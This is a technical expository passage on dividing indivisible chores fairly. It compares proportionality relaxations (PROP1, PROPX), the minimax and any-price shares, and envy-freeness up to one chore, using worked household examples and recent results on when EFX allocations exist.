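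On the weekly list, cooking is a burden of 6 points for Ana, the bathroom 3, shopping 2 and laundry 1, and her fair share is 4. Suppose she cooks and does the laundry, for a total of 7. Without the cooking she would bear 1, so her bundle passes PROP1. Without the laundry she would still bear 6, so it fails PROPX. Under PROP1, the household could even give Ana the bathroom as well. She would then bear 10 of her 12 points, while Ben does the shopping and Cem does nothing. Under PROPX, she can cook only if she does nothing else. If she doesn't cook, the heaviest load she can have is the bathroom and the shopping, which total 5.

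The household's first attempt put all three over their fair shares, at costs of 6, 6 and 5, but it still satisfies PROPX because Ana and Ben have one chore each and Cem's cost would be exactly 4 without the laundry.

Under either test, an agent can exceed her fair share by at most the cost of the chore she leaves out, so the gap between the tests is clearest on long lists of chores. If the flatmates draw up a rota for fifteen weeks, Ana's fair share is 60. She can bear up to 66 under PROP1, but at most 61 under PROPX if she does the laundry in at least one of those weeks.

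PROPX must hold whichever chore is left out, including one that costs the agent nothing. If Ana cooks and also feeds a cat she adores, at a cost of 0, she fails the test, because her cost is still above her fair share when the feeding is left out. Aziz and Li therefore distinguish a weaker version, in which agents leave out only chores that cost them something.

Ma and Wu recall that taking turns achieves PROP1. The agents pick in a fixed order, each taking the remaining chore that she minds least. Between one of agent i's picks and her next, the other n − 1 agents pick one chore each. Each of these chores costs her at least as much as her own pick, since she could have taken it instead. Her pick therefore accounts for at most 1/n of her cost for the group of n chores made up of her pick and theirs. Summing over the groups, all her picks except the last cost her at most c_i(M)/n in total.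 The agent whose turn would come next when the chores run out stays within her exact fair share, because n − 1 picks also follow her last one.

Turn-taking doesn't guarantee PROPX, because the flatmates leave the worst chores until the end. Suppose three flatmates divide four chores, which cost each of them 1, 1, 1 and 9. Whoever goes first takes a chore of cost 1 and later has to take the one of cost 9 as well, for a total of 10. Her fair share is 4, and leaving out the chore of cost 1 only reduces her total to 9.

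### Why goods are different

*Almost Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits Moulin, and also Li, Li and Wu, with the result that a PROPX allocation always exists for chores with additive costs, though one may not exist for goods. For goods, PROPX requires that each agent would reach her fair share if she received any one good she lacks, even the least valuable. *PROPm Allocations of Indivisible Goods to Multiple Agents* (2021) calls this overly demanding.

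Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation*, give an example in which every allocation leaves some agent below her fair share, even after adding the least valuable good she lacks. Three agents agree that five goods are worth 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, so each fair share is 13/3. If everyone gets at least one of the four big goods, two agents get exactly one, and at least one of those two lacks the small good. Adding it brings her to only 4. An agent with no big good also reaches at most 4, by holding the small good and adding a big one.

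If the same five numbers are costs, the problem disappears. One agent takes two big chores at a cost of 6, another takes a big chore and the small one at a cost of 4, and the third takes the last big chore at a cost of 3. Removing either of the first agent's chores would reduce her cost to 3.

Goods and chores differ here because the deciding good belongs to someone else, while the deciding chore is in the agent's own bundle. The good an agent lacks may be almost worthless to her, which makes the allowance almost worthless too. With chores, a procedure can control which chore each agent leaves out. If it hands the chores out from heaviest to mildest, the last chore an agent receives is her mildest. The procedure then only has to stop giving her chores once she has passed her fair share, and make sure someone is always left to take the next one.

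### Bid and take

Li, Li and Wu turn this idea into a method for any list of chores. It has three stages:

1. Sort each agent's costs from highest to lowest, and forget for now which chore each cost belongs to. This gives a list of m slots. Slot 1 costs every agent as much as her own worst chore, slot 2 as much as her second worst, and so on. All the agents now rank the slots alike, even though their costs differ.
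2. Go through the slots from the first to the last. Every agent starts out active, and each slot goes to the active agent whom it costs least. Once an agent's total exceeds her fair share, she becomes inactive and receives nothing more. Li, Li and Wu call this stage bid-and-take.
3. Go back through the slots from the last to the first. The holder of each slot picks, from the real chores that remain, the one she minds least.

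Suppose the flatmates are moving out and have five jobs to divide:

| | Cellar | Oven | Walls | Windows | Van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Ben | 12 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| Cem | 11 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 30 |

Each fair share is 10, and the cellar exceeds it for everyone, so no proportional allocation exists. Sorting the rows gives the slots, and the last line shows who takes each one:

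| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cem | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Taken by | Cem | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana |

Cem takes slot 1 at a cost of 11 and drops out at once. Ana bids lowest for slots 2, 4 and 5, and Ben for slot 3. Ana's total goes from 6 to 9 to 11, and she drops out after slot 5, the last on the list.

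The agents now pick real chores in reverse order. Ana takes the van for slot 5 and the windows for slot 4, and Ben takes the oven for slot 3. Only the cellar and the walls remain for slot 2. Ana takes the walls, which leaves the cellar for Cem. Ana bears 10, Ben 4 and Cem 11. Ana is within her fair share, and Cem exceeds his only because he does the cellar, the one chore that exceeds every agent's fair share on its own.

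The picking stage never makes anyone worse off than her slots would. When slot j comes up, m − j chores are gone. At least m − j + 1 chores cost the slot's holder no more than her j-th highest cost, so at least one of them remains. When Ana picked for slot 2, for example, three jobs were gone, and four jobs cost her 6 or less. Since each chore costs its holder at most as much as its slot, if an agent's bundle of slots satisfies PROPX, her bundle of chores does too.

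Bid-and-take gives everyone a PROPX bundle of slots. Before an agent received her last slot, she was within her fair share. That slot is the least burdensome to her of all those she has, so removing any one slot leaves her within her fair share.

The procedure must also never run out of active agents. Scale everyone's costs so that each agent's total is 1, and suppose that all the agents had dropped out while a slot was still left. Let Ana be the last to drop out. She was active whenever another agent took a slot, so each slot that Ben took would have cost her at least as much as it cost him. Ben's slots cost him more than 1/n in total, so they would also cost Ana more than 1/n. The same is true of every other agent's slots, and Ana's own slots cost her more than 1/n too. The slots handed out would then cost her more than 1 in total, which is impossible because the whole list costs her only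 1. Some agent is therefore always active.

The argument requires every agent's costs to have the same total, because the bidding involves comparing costs between agents. That comparison affects who gets which chore, but the fairness test uses only each agent's own costs. The method also works when obligations are unequal. Each agent's limit is then her obligation weight s_i, and the same proof holds because the weights sum to 1.

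Bid-and-take can miss a proportional allocation even when one exists. On the weekly list, Ana and Ben tie for two of the slots. If Ana takes both, she ends up with the bathroom and the shopping at a cost of 5, although the list has seven proportional allocations.

Li, Li and Wu describe a second way to fill the slots. It also starts with the heaviest, but gives each slot to an agent who envies nobody at that point. If everyone envies someone, each agent points to the bundle she likes best. Some of these pointers form a circle, and the agents on it swap bundles until somebody is free of envy. This method works only for equal obligations, but it keeps agents closer to the minimax share, defined below.

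### Rankings and comparisons

If agents can rank their chores but cannot put numbers on them, the first and last stages still work, and only the bidding needs a substitute. Li, Li and Wu give one heavy slot each to half of the agents (rounded down) and let the other half take turns through the remaining slots, from the heaviest to the mildest. An agent in the second half never bears more than twice her fair share, because her first slot is no heavier for her than any slot that went to the first half, and the rest of her bundle is no heavier for her than the bundle of anyone else in her half. The agents in the first half have only one chore each, so they satisfy PROPX. Everyone is therefore within twice the fair share after leaving out any one chore.

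No method that uses only rankings can do better than this factor of 2. Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, rank a long list of chores identically, and Ana gets the worst one. If she also gets another chore, the worst chore may be her entire burden, and she then bears twice her fair share even after leaving out the other chore. If she gets only the worst chore, Ben gets all the rest. He may mind all the chores equally, and he then bears nearly twice his fair share after leaving one out. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings cannot distinguish them.

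Comparisons between whole bundles give more information. Lin, Tao and colleagues studied procedures that can ask an agent only which of two bundles she finds lighter. Such a procedure never learns any costs, so it cannot work out anyone's fair share. In 2026 they proved that it can still find a PROP1 allocation using on the order of n³ log m questions.

One method builds a partial allocation in which nobody exceeds her fair share. In each phase, it splits the remaining chores into balanced blocks and pairs them with the bundles agents already hold. Each agent picks the pair she finds lightest. Since the n pairs don't overlap, her pick can't exceed her fair share, so agents can trade in a cycle where each takes the pair she picked. When fewer than n chores remain, each agent gets at most one more, which is the chore she leaves out in the PROP1 test.

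The number of questions grows with the logarithm of m, so doubling the number of chores adds a fixed number of questions for a group of a given size. Sorting 1,400 chores, by contrast, would take each agent thousands of comparisons. If the chores have a fixed order, such as houses along a street, and every agent must get a consecutive stretch, on the order of n⁵ log m questions are enough. The questions do become harder to answer, though, and someone comparing two bundles of several hundred tasks may be guessing.

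### Two people and two identical chores

Suppose Ana and Ben have two chores to divide, and each chore has a disutility of 1 for either of them. They could each do exactly their fair share of 1 by taking one chore each. But giving both chores to Ana and none to Ben also satisfies PROPX, because leaving out either chore reduces Ana's disutility from 2 to her fair share of 1.

The same thing happens in larger groups. When ten people divide ten equal chores, PROPX allows five of them to do two chores each while the other five do none.

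The main reply is that PROPX limits how far this can go. Li, Li and Wu prove that a PROPX bundle either contains one chore or has a load of at most twice the fair share. Suppose an agent has two or more chores, and let e be the mildest. The rest of her bundle has a load of at most her fair share, and e adds no more than that, so the total is at most twice her fair share. Ana's two chores are the worst case. PROP1 has no such limit, since it allowed Ana a load of 10 on the weekly list when her fair share was 4.

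This reply works as a defense of PROPX as a minimum standard, but it doesn't justify giving Ana both chores. A group that can find an exactly proportional allocation has no reason to settle for one that only passes the relaxed test, and with two agents and two chores, an exactly proportional allocation is easy to find.

PROPX can also treat loads of equal cost differently. Cooking costs Ana 6, and she passes if she does nothing else. The bathroom, the shopping and the laundry also cost her 6 together, but that load fails because she would still bear 5 without the laundry. If the household listed those three chores as a single job, she would pass. The result therefore depends on how the household lists the work as well as on how burdensome it is. In *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023) criticize PROP1 and PROPX because neither guarantees a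 limit on an agent's cost, whereas a benchmark share does.

### The minimax share

The best-known limit of that kind is the minimax share, the lowest one that n copies of agent i could all keep. It is also what she can guarantee herself if she divides the chores and may then have to take the worst bundle:

MMS_i = the minimum, over all ways of dividing M into bundles P_1, …, P_n, of the largest of c_i(P_1), …, c_i(P_n).

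The economist Eric Budish introduced the idea for goods in 2011. An agent dividing goods wants to make the smallest bundle as large as possible, so the share is called the "maximin share", and much of the literature on chores also uses that name.

The minimax share is at least the fair share, because the most costly of n bundles costs at least the average. It is also at least the cost of the agent's worst chore, because some bundle must contain that chore. It can be higher than both. With the three equal chores on which cut-and-choose failed, the fair share is 1.5 and each chore costs 1, but the minimax share is 2.

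An agent's minimax share is at least her fair share and at least the cost of any single chore. Every proportional allocation therefore keeps each agent within her minimax share. A PROPX allocation keeps each agent within twice her minimax share, since a PROPX bundle of two or more chores costs at most twice the fair share. PROP1 gives the same factor of 2, because each agent bears at most her fair share plus the cost of one chore.

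With two identical chores, the minimax share gives the sensible answer. Each agent can split the chores into two bundles of cost 1, so nobody should bear a cost above 1, and Ana can refuse an allocation that gives her both.

### When the minimax shares conflict

Two agents can always stay within their minimax shares by cutting and choosing. One splits the chores into two bundles that are both within her share, and the other picks a bundle. With three or more agents, it is not always possible to keep everyone within their minimax shares. Aziz, Rauchecker and colleagues (2017) were the first to show this for chores, in *Algorithms for Max-Min Share Fair Allocation of Indivisible Chores*.

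The lone-divider method can fail to give everyone a bundle within their minimax share when chores must stay whole. If Cem makes three bundles, each within his minimax share, and takes one that Ana and Ben both reject, the remaining chores cost Ana less than twice her minimax share. But there may be no way to split them into two bundles that are both within that share, because her own division of the full list relied on chores that Cem now has.

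Cases in which no division keeps everyone within her minimax share are rare and intricate. Feige, Sapir and Tauber found one with three agents and nine chores, in which somebody bears at least 44/43 of her minimax share, or about 2% too much, however the chores are divided. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) raises this ratio to 31/30, or about 3% too much, with four agents and eleven chores. It also shows that for every sufficiently large number of agents n, there are lists of chores for which somebody must exceed her minimax share by at least a constant times 1/(log n)².

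Ma and Wu cite a proof by Hsu that an allocation within everyone's minimax share always exists for n agents and at most n + 5 chores, which covers three agents with eight chores. For large groups, Feige's *On MMS allocations with few items* (2026) extends this guarantee to up to about n + 0.52 log₂ n chores. Ezra and Garbuz's examples, in which no such allocation exists, have only a constant multiple of log n more chores than agents, so the number of extra chores the guarantee allows can't grow faster than log n.

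Everyone's minimax share can also always be respected when each agent uses only two different costs, however many chores there are. An example is a household in which each person rates every chore as easy or hard and chooses their own two numbers for those ratings.

There is always a division that keeps everyone within a fixed multiple of their minimax share, and researchers have steadily lowered that multiple. The 2017 work achieved 2, and others reduced it to 4/3 and then 11/9. In 2023 Xin Huang and Erel Segal-Halevi reached 13/11 (about 1.18), which is still the best known for groups of every size. The smallest multiple that can always be guaranteed lies between 31/30 and 13/11.

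The best possible factor also approaches 1 as the group grows. Lin, Liu and colleagues proved in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (November 2026) that, for any ε between 0 and 1, a large enough group can always keep everyone within 1 + ε times her minimax share, however many chores there are. Their bound on the excess shrinks in proportion to (log log n / log n)^(1/24), where n is the number of agents. This expression is still above 0.9 for a million agents, so the result has no practical use for a household or an office, where the factor of 13/11 is the relevant one.

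Allocations can still come close to the minimax share when agents can't state their costs. If agents only rank the chores, a factor of 8/5 is possible, but according to *Almost Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Chores* no method can guarantee less than 1.405. Lin, Tao and colleagues showed that asking agents to compare bundles lowers the factor to just above 13/11, and that the number of questions again grows only with log m for a group of fixed size. They also showed that comparisons alone can't always do better than 31/30. The result for large groups also holds with comparisons.

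A group that can leave a few chores undone needs no approximation. Ma and Wu prove that with four or more agents, leaving at most n − 3 chores undone is enough to keep everyone within the minimax share that she computed from the full list. A slightly weaker bound of n − 2 follows from methods described above:

1. One agent divides the chores into n bundles within her minimax share, as in the lone-divider method, and the agents outside the stuck group take bundles that everybody in the group rejects.
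2. If k agents remain, the rest of the chores costs each of them less than k times her minimax share. They take turns picking.
3. Turn-taking keeps one of them within her fair share of these remaining chores, which is below her minimax share. Each of the others gets there by dropping one chore.

The group leaves out at most k − 1 chores, and k is at most n − 1 because the divider is never in the stuck group. For four agents, Ma and Wu use a sharper argument to show that leaving out one chore is always enough, and the example with eleven chores shows that it is sometimes necessary.

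An agent can test PROPX by adding up all her chores except the mildest, but computing a minimax share is NP-hard. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2026) places the question of whether a group can respect all the minimax shares higher still, among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly if it got instant answers to a series of NP questions. But for three people with a dozen chores, a computer can find each minimax share by trying all the divisions.

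### One chore that dwarfs the rest

Ten agents must divide ten chores. For every agent, one chore has disutility 9 and the other nine have disutility 1 each. The total is 18, so the fair share is 1.8. However an agent splits the chores into ten bundles, one bundle contains the heavy chore, so the minimax share is 9.

One person can do the heavy chore, a second can do all nine mild ones, and the other eight can do nothing. Each worker bears a burden of 9, so nobody exceeds their minimax share. The second worker does five times her fair share, although nine people could have done one mild chore each. Li, Li and Wu use a general version of this example, in which the gap grows in proportion to n.

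PROPX rules this out. The person with the heavy chore can have no other, and nobody else can have more than two mild ones, since a person with three would still bear 2 after one was removed. At least six people must therefore have chores.

The minimax share is too lenient here because the heavy chore raises the limit for all ten people, including the nine who don't do it. PROPX makes an allowance only for the person who does it. With two identical chores, PROPX is too lenient because it disregards a chore when it doesn't need to. Li, Li and Wu conclude that PROPX may be the more reliable relaxation of proportionality, since a PROPX allocation always exists and never gives anyone more than twice their minimax share, whereas an allocation that respects the minimax share can be very far from satisfying PROPX.

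That conclusion is convincing for lists with one or two dominant chores, but if the chores are few and similar, the minimax share is the better guide. A group can satisfy both standards, because the method that trades bundles along circles of envy always gives an allocation that is PROPX and keeps everyone within 4/3 of her minimax share. With two identical chores, the 4/3 limit prevents one person from doing both, since she would bear twice her minimax share. In the example with the heavy chore, PROPX prevents anyone from doing all the mild ones. The person with the heavy chore still bears five times her fair share, which no allocation of whole chores can change.

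### The any-price share and Hill's share

The minimax share is a poor fit for unequal obligations because it is based on dividing the chores into n bundles for n agents with equal obligations. The any-price share, which Li, Li and Wu adapted from goods to chores, accounts for each agent's obligation weight s_i. An opponent assigns the chores rewards that add up to 1, choosing them to make the agent's resulting cost as high as possible. The agent then chooses the lowest-cost set of chores whose rewards total at least s_i, and the cost of that set is her any-price share.

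A person's any-price share is at least s_i · c_i(M), because the opponent can set rewards in proportion to her costs. It is also at least the cost of her worst chore, because the opponent can put the whole reward on that chore. A weighted PROPX allocation therefore costs each person at most twice her any-price share, and Aziz and Li report that Feige and Huang have since shown that a factor of 1.733 is always attainable. The any-price share can be a very loose limit for people who owe little. If Ben owes a fifth of the weekly work, his weighted fair share is 2.4, but his any-price share is at least 6, the cost of the bathroom.

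Li, Moulin and colleagues take a different approach, which Theodore Hill devised for goods in 1987. They compute a limit from just the number of agents, the number of chores and α, the fraction of an agent's total cost that comes from her worst chore. The limit is the highest minimax share that anyone with those numbers could have. When α is above 1/(n + 1) and there are more chores than agents, the formula is simple:

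- If α is at most 2/(n + 2), the limit is 2(1 − α)/n of the total cost.
- If α is larger, the limit is α itself, so the worst chore alone decides it. Li, Moulin and colleagues call this the "chore from hell" effect.

Cooking is half of Ana's total, which is more than 2/5, so her limit on the weekly list is 6, the same as her minimax share. Cem's worst chore is a third of his total, so his limit is 2 × (2/3)/3 = 4/9 of 12, or about 5.3, while his minimax share is 4.

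The limit can fall when the worst chore gets worse. If there are three agents and four chores that each make up a quarter of an agent's total, somebody has to do two chores and bear half the total. When the worst chore is a third of the total, less remains to spread over the other bundles, and the limit drops to 4/9. Li, Moulin and colleagues remove these dips so that the limit never falls as α rises. A group can always respect the resulting limit for everyone at once. Cem's limit then rises to 6.

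Before this adjustment, the limits computed from α are at most twice the minimax share. In most of the cases that Li, Moulin and colleagues tested on synthetic and real data, the limits were within a factor of about 1.1 of that share. An agent can work out her limit with a pocket calculator, and a fast algorithm finds an allocation that respects the adjusted limits.

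## Envy-freeness up to one chore compared with the relaxed fair share

Overlooking one chore per agent works for envy-freeness as well as for the fair share. An allocation is envy-free up to one chore, or EF1, if for any two agents i and j, either i has no chores or her bundle contains a chore e such that

c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ c_i(X_j).

An allocation is envy-free up to any chore, or EFX, if the inequality holds for every chore e in each agent's bundle. As with PROP1 and PROPX, an agent leaves out her most burdensome chore to check EF1 and her least burdensome to check EFX. She then compares the rest with whichever other agent's bundle she finds least burdensome, rather than with a fixed fraction of the whole list. Researchers first defined both criteria for goods, where an agent imagines removing an item from the other person's bundle. *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and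 chores* (Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2018) extended EF1 to lists that mix goods with chores.

On the weekly list, suppose Ana cleans the bathroom and does the laundry, Ben cooks and Cem shops. This is one of the seven proportional allocations, and Ana bears exactly her fair share of 4. She envies Cem, because the shopping would cost her only 2. Without the bathroom she would bear 1, so the allocation is EF1. Without the laundry she would still bear 3, so it is not EFX, even though everyone has an exact fair share.

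### Which criterion implies which

Every EFX allocation is PROPX. Li and colleagues prove this with the same kind of sum that derives proportionality from envy-freeness. Take any agent i and any chore e in her bundle. EFX gives c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ c_i(X_j) for every other agent j. The inequality also holds for j = i, because leaving out a chore cannot raise her cost. Adding up all n inequalities gives

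n · c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ c_i(M),

and dividing by n gives PROPX.

EF1 implies PROP1 in the same way, with one extra step. The chore whose removal ends Ana's envy of Ben may not be the one whose removal ends her envy of Cem, but the sum must use the same chore for everybody. Removing her highest-cost chore works in every case because it lowers her cost the most.

The first of these implications fails for goods. *Mixed Fair Division* (2023), a survey, notes that neither EFX nor PROPX implies the other for goods. For example, if three agents all value five goods at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, no PROPX allocation exists, but an EFX allocation does, as it does for any three agents with additive values.

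For chores, EFX implies PROPX and EF1 implies PROP1, but neither converse holds. Suppose Ana and Ben divide two identical chores, each with a burden of 1, and Ana gets both. Leaving out either chore reduces her burden to 1, which is her proportional share, so the allocation is PROPX and therefore PROP1. But Ben's burden is 0, so the allocation is neither EFX nor EF1.

Some algebra explains the difference. The PROPX inequality, c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ c_i(M)/n, is equivalent to

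c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ (c_i(M) − c_i(X_i \ {e})) / (n − 1).

The right-hand side is the average cost of the other agents' bundles after one of them takes over chore e. Under PROPX, an agent who hands any one of her chores to someone else must then bear no more than the others' average cost. Under EFX, if any one of her chores is removed, she must bear no more than the agent with the lightest load. If Ana hands Ben one of the two identical chores, they have one each, so the allocation satisfies PROPX. If the chore is removed instead, she has one and he has none, so it violates EFX.

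Even an exactly proportional allocation can fail EF1. In the household where Cem was idle, Ana did chore x and Ben did chore y, each at a cost of 4. Suppose the flatmates list each of these chores as two equal halves. If Ana does both halves of x, Ben does both halves of y and Cem does nothing, the costs are the same as before. But removing one half still leaves Ana with a cost of 2, while Cem's empty bundle would cost her nothing, so she still envies him.

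A proportional division of chores can fail even the epistemic version of EF1, which requires only that, for each agent, some division of the remaining items among the others would leave her envy-free up to one item. Garg and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division*, found that every proportional division of goods meets this test when values are additive. For chores, suppose Ana does two chores that cost her 1 each, and the only other chore, which would cost her 10, goes to Ben or Cem. Her fair share is 4, and her chores cost her only 2. But whoever gets the third chore, either Ben or Cem does nothing, and Ana would envy that person even after dropping one of her own chores.

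### Why taking turns gives EF1

A group can always reach EF1 by taking turns picking chores, the method that also gives PROP1. Ana does not envy Ben once the last chore she picked is set aside, because each of her other chores can be matched with the one Ben picked next. She minds Ben's chore at least as much as her own, since she could have had it instead. This holds whether Ana or Ben picks first.

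The chore she sets aside is also her costliest, because she picked the less costly ones first, so the argument establishes EF1 but not EFX. In the earlier example with chores of cost 1, 1, 1 and 9, taking turns produces an allocation that is EF1 but not PROPX. Giving Ana both identical chores is PROPX but not EF1, so neither EF1 nor PROPX implies the other.

Taking turns can fail to achieve EF1 if the list includes something people enjoy. Suppose Ana and Ben both value walking the dog at 2 and each of three chores at −3. Ana takes the dog, Ben a chore, Ana a chore and Ben the last chore. Ana's total is −1 and Ben's is −6. He would still envy her if he dropped a chore or if she lost the dog. Aziz and colleagues restore EF1 by having people take turns twice, first for the chores and then in reverse order for everything else.

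If everyone ranks the chores alike, a group can also reach EFX by the method that trades bundles along circles of envy. This works because the last chore an agent receives is the mildest in her bundle, and without it she envied nobody. When rankings differ, Li and colleagues apply the method to slots rather than to the chores themselves. The agents then pick real chores, which preserves PROPX but can destroy EFX, as the next example shows.

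### Four agents and thirteen chores

Until 2026 nobody knew whether every list of chores with additive costs has an EFX allocation. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, proved that some do not. For every n ≥ 4 they construct a list on which no allocation among n agents is EFX. Their list for four agents has thirteen chores of three kinds, called large, red and blue here:

| | 3 large chores | 5 red chores | 5 blue chores | Total | Fair share |
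|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each | 100 | 25 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each | 100 | 25 |

Suppose an EFX allocation existed. Each agent's bundle, without its least costly chore, would then cost no more than any other agent's bundle, by her own estimate.

1. Nobody has two large chores. In each agent's view the lightest of the four bundles costs at most 25, so no remainder can exceed 25. An agent with three large chores, or with two and anything else, has a remainder of at least 40. An agent with exactly two has a remainder of 20, so each of the other three bundles must cost her at least 20. Together they cost her 60, so each costs exactly 20. One of them is then the third large chore alone, and the other two contain all the red and blue chores. But one of those two has at least three of the five chores that cost her 7, which makes 21.
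2. Three agents therefore have one large chore each and the fourth has none. The groups are symmetric, so let agent 1 be the one without.
3. Everyone must think that agent 1's bundle costs at least 20. Suppose an agent with a large chore thought it cost less. She could have no other chore, since her remainder would then be at least 20. Her bundle would cost everyone 20, so the other two agents with large chores could each have at most one more chore. Agent 1 would be left with at least eight of the ten red and blue chores, at a cost of at least 5 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 26. Her remainder would be at least 25, which is more than 20. Agent 1's own view matches agent 2's, so the bound holds for her too.
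4. Agent 1 must have at least three red and three blue chores. With only two blue ones, her bundle would cost agent 2 at most 5 + 14 = 19. With only two red ones, it would cost agents 3 and 4 at most 19.
5. Agent 1 then bears at least 3 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 24, and her remainder is at least 23. At most two blue chores are left for the other three agents, so one of them has none. That agent has a large chore and at most two red ones, which would cost agent 1 at most 22. Since 23 exceeds 22, the allocation is not EFX.

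He and Tao describe the difficulty as filling a gap. Someone must go without a large chore, and she must do enough small ones to satisfy the people who have one. People disagree about which chores are small, so a load that looks heavy enough to all the others is too heavy for her. With goods, a group can start from a big bundle and remove items one by one, as long as somebody still thinks the rest is worth as much as a large good. When the group has to stop, nobody thinks the bundle would be worth more than a large good after losing another item. Chores require a bundle that everyone thinks is heavy enough and that the person who takes it thinks is only just heavy enough, and such a bundle may not exist.

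### The same thirteen chores within everyone's fair share

The list has no EFX allocation, but a simple calculation shows that it has an exactly proportional one. Give each of the first three agents a large chore, split the red chores between agents 1 and 2, and give agent 4 all the blue ones:

| | Bundle | Her cost | Without her mildest chore | Lightest other bundle, to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
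| Agent 1 | 1 large, 2 red | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Agent 2 | 1 large, 3 red | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Agent 3 | 1 large | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 5 blue | 5 | 4 | 20 |

No agent bears more than 25. The allocation is also EF1, because agents 1 and 2 would bear only 2 and 3 without their large chores. It fails EFX only because 21 and 22 exceed 20. Moving one red chore from agent 2 to agent 4 reduces the failure to 21 against 20 and leaves agent 4 bearing 12.

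The same is true of He and Tao's lists for larger groups. With n agents there are n − 1 large chores and s chores of each color, where s is n + 1 if n is even and n + 2 if n is odd. Small chores cost 1 or s + 2, and a large chore costs r = s(s + 3)/2. The fair share is r + r/n, so an agent with a large chore can also do r/n chores of her cheap color, which is more than (s + 3)/2. Two agents who find red cheap can therefore do all the red chores between them in addition to a large chore each. One agent who finds blue cheap does all the blue chores, and each remaining agent does a large chore. So for every n ≥ 4, there is a list with no EFX allocation whose chores can be divided to give everybody an exact fair share.

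The fair share is easier to satisfy because it stays fixed when the group rearranges the chores. The slot method illustrates this. All four agents have the same costs when sorted from highest to lowest: three of 20, five of 7 and five of 1. The group can divide these slots so that the allocation is EFX, at costs of 27, 27, 23 and 23. When the agents then pick real chores, agents 1 and 2 each get a large chore and a red one, agent 3 gets a large chore and three blue ones, and agent 4 gets three red chores and two blue ones. Their costs are 21, 21, 23 and 23, so nobody is worse off than with the slots and everyone is within 25. But the cost of agent 4's bundle to agent 1 also falls, from 23 as slots to 3 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 17 as real chores. Agent 1 still bears 20 without her red chore, so EFX fails.

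This is a good reason to prefer the fair share as a standard that a group can promise in advance, but a weaker reason to think the resulting allocations are fairer. Agents 3 and 4 have identical costs, yet in the table agent 3 bears 20 and agent 4 bears 5. Agent 3 envies agent 4, but she has no complaint under proportionality. She has none under EFX either, because she has only one chore. The allocation fails EFX because of agents 1 and 2, whose complaint is about a difference of one or two points out of a hundred.

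Nor is comparing bundles hopeless in general, since EF1 is always attainable. What can fail is the stricter version, in which an agent may leave out only her mildest chore. For goods, the two strict criteria behave differently:

| | Chores | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| PROP1 and EF1 | Always exist | Always exist |
| PROPX | Always exists | Can fail with three agents |
| EFX | Can fail with four or more agents | Always exists for up to three agents; open for four or more |

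The last entry is for additive values. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) still listed that question as open in October 2026, though the answer is known to be yes for four agents and up to nine goods.

### How close to EFX a group can get

Since an exact EFX allocation does not always exist, researchers look for approximate ones. An allocation is λ-EFX if each agent, after leaving out any one of her chores, finds the rest at most λ times as burdensome as any other agent's bundle. The first general method, by Shengwei Zhou and Xiaowei Wu, guarantees a factor of 3n² − n, which is 44 for four agents. In 2025 Jugal Garg, Aniket Murhekar and John Qin proved that a 4-EFX allocation always exists for any number of agents. *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (Garg and Murhekar, 2025) lowered the factor to 2.

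The proof starts from an EF1 allocation and repairs it by exchanges. By EF1, Ana's bundle without its heaviest chore is no heavier to her than any other bundle. Suppose she nevertheless violates 2-EFX, and the bundle she finds lightest is Ben's. She takes all of Ben's chores and gives him her heaviest one. Her new bundle is at most twice as heavy to her as Ben's old one, because the chores she kept are together no heavier than the ones she took. The chore she gave away is heavier to her than Ben's old bundle, or she would not have violated 2-EFX, so her new bundle is at most twice as heavy to her as any other. Ben satisfies EFX because he has only one chore.

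Later exchanges could undo earlier ones, so the starting allocation must meet further conditions. For instance, the chores Ana keeps must be no worse for her than any heavy chore that another agent might give away. Garg and Murhekar get a suitable starting allocation from a theorem by Ryoga Mahara on allocations that are both EF1 and Pareto optimal, and then need at most n exchanges. Mahara's proof does not provide a fast way to find such an allocation for a large group, although a fast method exists for any fixed number of agents.

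In November 2026, *Polynomial-Time Approximate EFX for Chores via Flow and Matching* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (Murhekar, 2026) gave fast methods for groups of any size, with a factor of 3 + ε for any small positive ε. Both treat chores as paid work. Each chore gets a price, and each agent does only work that costs her about the least per unit of pay. The algorithms cap the pay from any single chore, so that one very large chore does not distort everyone's earnings, and adjust the prices until all agents earn roughly the same. This first stage splits chores into fractions. The second stage rounds the fractions to whole chores, and the third repairs the remaining envy by exchanges like Ana's.

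Qin and colleagues prove, using an example with four agents and ten chores, that no method can bring the factor down to 1.1 in every case. On a scale where a large chore costs 100, the example has three large chores, one chore that costs everyone about 63, and two groups of three small chores. Two agents rate the chores in the first group at 0, 10 and 10 and each chore in the second at about 70, and the other two do the reverse. In every allocation, some agent's cost without her mildest chore is more than 1.1 times what another agent's bundle would cost her. The fair share here is about 148, and it is again easy to meet. Three agents do a large chore each, two of them also split the small chores they barely mind, and the fourth does everything else, so nobody bears more than about 110.

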